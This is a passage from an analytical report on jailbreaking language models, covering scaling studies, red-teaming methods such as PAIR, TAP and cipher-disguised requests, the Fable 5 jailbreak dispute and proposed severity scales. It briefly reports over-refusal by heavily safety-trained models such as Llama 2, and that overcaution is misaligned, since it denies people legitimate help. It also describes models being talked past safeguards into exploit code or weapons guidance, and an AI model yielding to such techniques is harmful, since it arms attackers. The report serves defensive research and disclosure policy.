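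Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both sides spend more. They estimated how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against models with different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the points fall roughly on straight lines, which means that:

A = c × D^s

A is the amount of computing the attacker uses, D is the amount the defender uses, and c and s are constants for a given model. The slope s was below 1 for every model size tested. If s were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much computing would only double the amount the attacker needed. But c was higher for larger models, so the same amount of training gave them more protection. If that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more computing than defending.

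This is a long extrapolation from small models and one kind of attack. The classifier results are still relevant to chatbots because companies use classifiers as safeguards. These results suggest that making a classifier bigger doesn't make it safer without also training it against attacks.

### When the target is smarter than the attacker

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the capability explanation in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models and used them to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 combinations. The attackers used PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each. The team measured the capability of both attackers and targets with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

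More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. The success rate fell slowly as a target's score approached the best attacker's score of about 62%, then quickly once the target passed it. The fitted curve had an R² of 0.83 after the team excluded four early Llama models.

Panfilov and colleagues therefore predict success from the gap between the two scores:

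logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) − 0.79

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The constants describe the median trend across targets. For an attacker that scores 62%, the formula predicts success on about 51% of requests when the target scores 50%, 31% when the target also scores 62%, 9% when it scores 80%, and 2% when it scores 90%.

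The R² of 0.83 is much higher than the Institute's 0.097, but the two studies used different models and attackers. Panfilov and colleagues included models with as few as a billion parameters, so capability varied much more than it did among the competition's leading models. Their attackers were also fixed programs, most of them weaker than the strongest targets, whereas the competition drew skilled people who learned as they went.

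The study also can't fully separate the effect of capability from that of defence. Its most capable targets were closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which probably also had more safety training. Panfilov and colleagues would have liked to measure how much computing power went into each target's safety training, but companies rarely publish this.

The four excluded models are evidence for targeted defence. They were among the least capable targets, yet they resisted far stronger attackers. The researchers attribute this to heavy safety training. Llama 2 is known for refusing too much, and the small Llama 3 had apparently been trained on attacks. Later Llama models were more capable but followed the general trend again. Enough safety training can evidently make a weak model hard to jailbreak, and a company can lose that advantage in later models if it doesn't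 keep up the effort.

Even if capability does protect a model, that protection weakens as attackers improve. By the formula, an attacker whose test score rises from 62% to 80% increases its success rate against a target scoring 80% from 9% to 31%. A new open-weight model can therefore make older systems easier to break. Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them, but they represent a person by a single fixed test score of 89.8%. That doesn't describe specialists who keep inventing attacks well, and the Institute's testers were still breaking GPT-5.6 within hours in 2026.

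### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models allow a cleaner test because researchers can make the same model reason for longer without retraining it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI did this with o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). When the rule was unambiguous, such as to solve a sum and ignore any instructions inside marked text, more reasoning drove the success rate of most attacks towards zero.

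Longer reasoning made the models more resistant to 35 known jailbreaks from papers and social media. But an automated attacker that revised its prompts after each failure kept succeeding within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. The researchers attributed this more to unclear rules than to weak models. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request and asked for related information with legitimate uses, which OpenAI's policy might allow a model to give.

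Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Longer reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, though each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. The Institute's times differ by much more, a factor of about 40 between 10 minutes and seven hours.

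Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open-weight models. Raising QwQ-32B's reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions it ignored from 35% to about 75%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests barely changed, with Qwen3-8B staying at around 70%. When the team judged the reasoning as well as the final answer, longer reasoning made the models less safe because it gave them more room to write something harmful. This matters for open-weight models because their users can read the reasoning.

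Reasoning seems to help a model apply a rule it already has, but developers still have to write the rule clearly and train the model on it, as OpenAI does with deliberative alignment. General capability and targeted defence are therefore partly complementary, because a more capable model benefits more from the same safety work but gains little without it.

### Differences that capability can't explain

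Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but only 10 minutes on other subjects. General capability can't easily explain this difference, because it doesn't change with the subject the user asks about. Extra monitoring for biology is the obvious cause, but it may not be the only one, since the Institute points out that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend.

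Companies differ almost as much. Davies reports times of around 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its tools. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost was more than $14,000. All three were leading models when FAR.AI tested them in July 2026, and no plausible difference in intelligence could explain a 240-fold difference in cost.

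The gap between companies hasn't closed since. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of working on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026.

Developers can't keep most of their defences in place on open-weight models. These models have become much more capable, but according to the summary of Davies's talk, they are about 15 times easier to break than closed systems. The Institute has seen little progress in protecting them, even in academic work. One possible approach is to leave certain harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous skill a jailbreak would unlock. Early results are promising, but nobody yet knows how precisely this works.

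Greater capability can even weaken a defence, since attackers can hide a request in a cipher that the model can read but its classifier can't. The Institute warns that more capable systems may be easier to attack for this reason if their safeguards don't keep up.

### The price of targeted defence

Companies don't defend every subject as heavily as biology, mainly because doing so would make models refuse too many harmless requests. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a study of open-weight models, found that those with the strongest safety training often resisted attacks but also refused more requests, or failed to answer at all.

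A narrow classifier can avoid most of this drawback. Anthropic's second-generation system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. If a company ran 20 classifiers with that rate, each for a different subject, and no two flagged the same request, together they would flag 1% of traffic. The true figure would probably be much higher, because novelists, journalists and fraud investigators often ask about violence, propaganda and scams, whereas few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent.

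Customers notice blocked requests, so a developer can lose business by defending these subjects well. Rankings that reward refusals alone would make the problem worse. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests, including disguised ones, and on answering harmless ones.

Subjects without targeted defences therefore depend on the model's ordinary refusal training and whatever small benefit comes from greater capability. That would fit Franco's results for Claude Fable 5.1, which resisted attacks far better on cybersecurity than on fraud or psychological manipulation. Protection can be uneven even within a defended subject. The Institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

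Developers may need to invest more in testing models for manipulative ability. Panfilov and colleagues found that a model's score on social-science questions, including psychology, was the best predictor of its skill as an attacker, ahead of its scientific or technical knowledge. They suggest that persuading a person and jailbreaking a model may draw on similar abilities, and warn that developers test for these much less than for dangerous technical knowledge.

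## What should count as breaking a more capable model

Two models can fail equally often under attack and still pose very different risks, because a jailbreak is only as dangerous as the help it unlocks. A rough way to express this is:

extra help = ASR × (share of a task the jailbroken model can do − share the attacker could do anyway)

Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time on an older model that can do 30% of the work in some harmful project, while free tools can do 25%. Jailbreaking the model then adds an average of 0.20 × 0.05, or one percentage point, to the share of the work an attacker can get done. Now suppose attacks succeed just as often on a newer model that can do 80% of the work, when free tools can do 40%. Jailbreaking that model adds 0.20 × 0.40, or eight points. If the developer had halved the success rate, it would still add four points, four times as much as with the older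 model. Once free tools can also do 80% of the work, jailbreaking the newer model adds nothing.

Some jailbreaks also make a model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tested eight jailbreaks on models trained to refuse harmless subjects such as maths, where answers are easy to check. All eight got past the maths refusals, but the models' accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Developers can't count on this effect, though, because the jailbreak that OpenAI tried on GPT-5.6 Sol barely lowered the model's score on cybersecurity tasks.

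### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. Shortly after the model's release on 9 June, a well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it and shared screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

In *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny hadn't really jailbroken Fable 5. The company said a real jailbreak would have to get past the separate classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, whereas Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused. Anthropic added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information already in public sources. Many studies that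 report attack success rates use a much broader definition, which counts talking a model out of its refusals as a jailbreak even if the classifiers would have stopped something worse.

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also raised the matter with US officials, as part of a broader concern about what leading models can do.

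On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's answer

The government had good reason to worry about any gap in Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and someone had got past them within three days. Nobody could immediately know how much more the technique might unlock. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials reportedly saw export controls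 as the fastest way to limit misuse in the meantime. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no leading company could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able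 to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. The government's letter had not detailed its concern.

Further testing strengthened Anthropic's case. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. So the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker little or nothing new. But this comparison covers only the answers the researchers got from Fable 5. To show that the technique was harmless, someone would also have had to try using it to get answers that only a Mythos-class model can give.

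Anthropic also calls the unlocked behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work", which describes finding vulnerabilities better than it describes writing the exploit. In a later post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category the classifiers are supposed to block. Professional testers write such code every day, but the safeguard had still partly failed.

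### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic's new classifier blocks requests like those in Amazon's report but, as Tom's Hardware points out, doesn't remove the model's ability to fulfil them. The government let a group of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department after weeks of negotiation. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

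Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, their assessment of the old safeguards, which had prompted the suspension, supports Anthropic's view that a recall was out of proportion to the finding, although officials didn't have those results on 12 June.

### A scale for severity

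The two sides had no shared standard for deciding how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
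| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

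The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and attackers don't need the model to find it.

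By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0, since weaker models could match everything in the report. Anthropic had used this comparison to defend itself on 12 June, and then made it the first axis of its scale. The comparison is still sensible, because help that anyone can get elsewhere does little for an attacker. But its result depends on how hard the finder pushed the technique. If a researcher stops after a few mild examples, perhaps out of caution, a dangerous jailbreak may look harmless in the report.

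The scale also covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic's cyber classifiers aren't meant to cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or something similar. The scale would therefore miss much of what Franco found in Fable 5.1, whose main weaknesses included white-collar crime and psychological manipulation.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* had already compared Anthropic's draft to CVSS.

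The Forum's main criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The fourth, discoverability, isn't a main criterion, though the Forum may treat it as part of ease of deployment. On Anthropic's scale, a secret jailbreak can become more severe when someone posts it online, even though the model hasn't changed. A score without discoverability would stay the same after the leak, which makes it better for comparing two models but worse for deciding what to fix first. The Forum also represents several competing developers, so its system is more likely than one company's draft to become a common standard.

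Both systems need a baseline for judging capability gain. Assessors can compare a model with the tools that existed on a fixed date or with whatever is available now. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats this choice as an open question. The Log4Shell example uses a moving baseline, which reflects what a jailbreak adds today but can let risk rise gradually. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the same abilities in everyone else's models stop counting as a gain. Each company can then truthfully call its own jailbreaks minor while attackers as a group become much more capable. FAR.AI similarly argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that attackers can try another model when one refuses, so overall security depends on the weakest model.

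A fixed baseline avoids the creep of a moving one, but it would eventually lead evaluators to rate a model as dangerous for explaining things anyone can find with a search engine. Someone comparing two generations of models could use both baselines. The fixed one would show how much more help a jailbreak of the newer model gives, and the moving one would show how much of that help attackers can't already get elsewhere.

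### Developers grading their own failures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object that developers judge the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Developers like to advertise that their models survived outside testing, so they have a reason to play down a successful attack. Fear of lawsuits can give them another reason, since a written record of a danger might help someone prove negligence. Both writers have a stake in this because Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks to companies and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for them.

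In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving such weapons, but participants must sign agreements that stop them from discussing their findings without permission, even after the company has fixed the problem. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay, but anyone can submit without signing such an agreement and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

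Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale, which addresses part of their objection. Outsiders can read the criteria and dispute a rating, and the company can't lower a total once it has added up the scores. But most of the discretion comes earlier, when someone decides whether capability gain is zero. If Anthropic makes that decision alone, it can end the assessment with a single judgement about what other tools can do.

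Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want independent experts to hear appeals, and eventually a separate organisation to receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company. They would base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

The industry's own plans don't go that far. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body would be modelled on the US regulator for brokers. That regulator answers to a government agency, but according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the new body would have no government oversight. It could stop one company from using laxer criteria than its rivals, but all of them would still benefit from lenient ones.

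### Many small breaches

A severity scale rates one jailbreak at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up from many minor ones. The total harm from attacks is roughly the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. A jailbreak that raised each of these by 10% would raise the total by about 46% (1.1^4 = 1.46), even if experts learned nothing new from it. Anthropic gives its top score for capability gain to expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts. A jailbreak that gives modest help to many beginners could therefore score low and still do a lot of damage.

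Anthropic can fairly reply that if a model's help adds nothing to what people can get elsewhere, it still adds nothing when many people get it. This is true only if the alternatives are just as quick, cheap and reliable, and a small advantage in any of these matters more in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could produce the exploit in Amazon's report, but not whether they did so as easily as Fable 5.

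The CJS scale partly allows for accumulated harm, because assessors can raise a jailbreak's rating when it combines with other unfixed ones to create a much greater risk. This helps when one attacker links several narrow jailbreaks, but not when thousands of people each use the same minor one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation publish how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how severe they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. To estimate accumulated harm, the organisation would also need to know how often people use each jailbreak, which only the developers can see in their logs.
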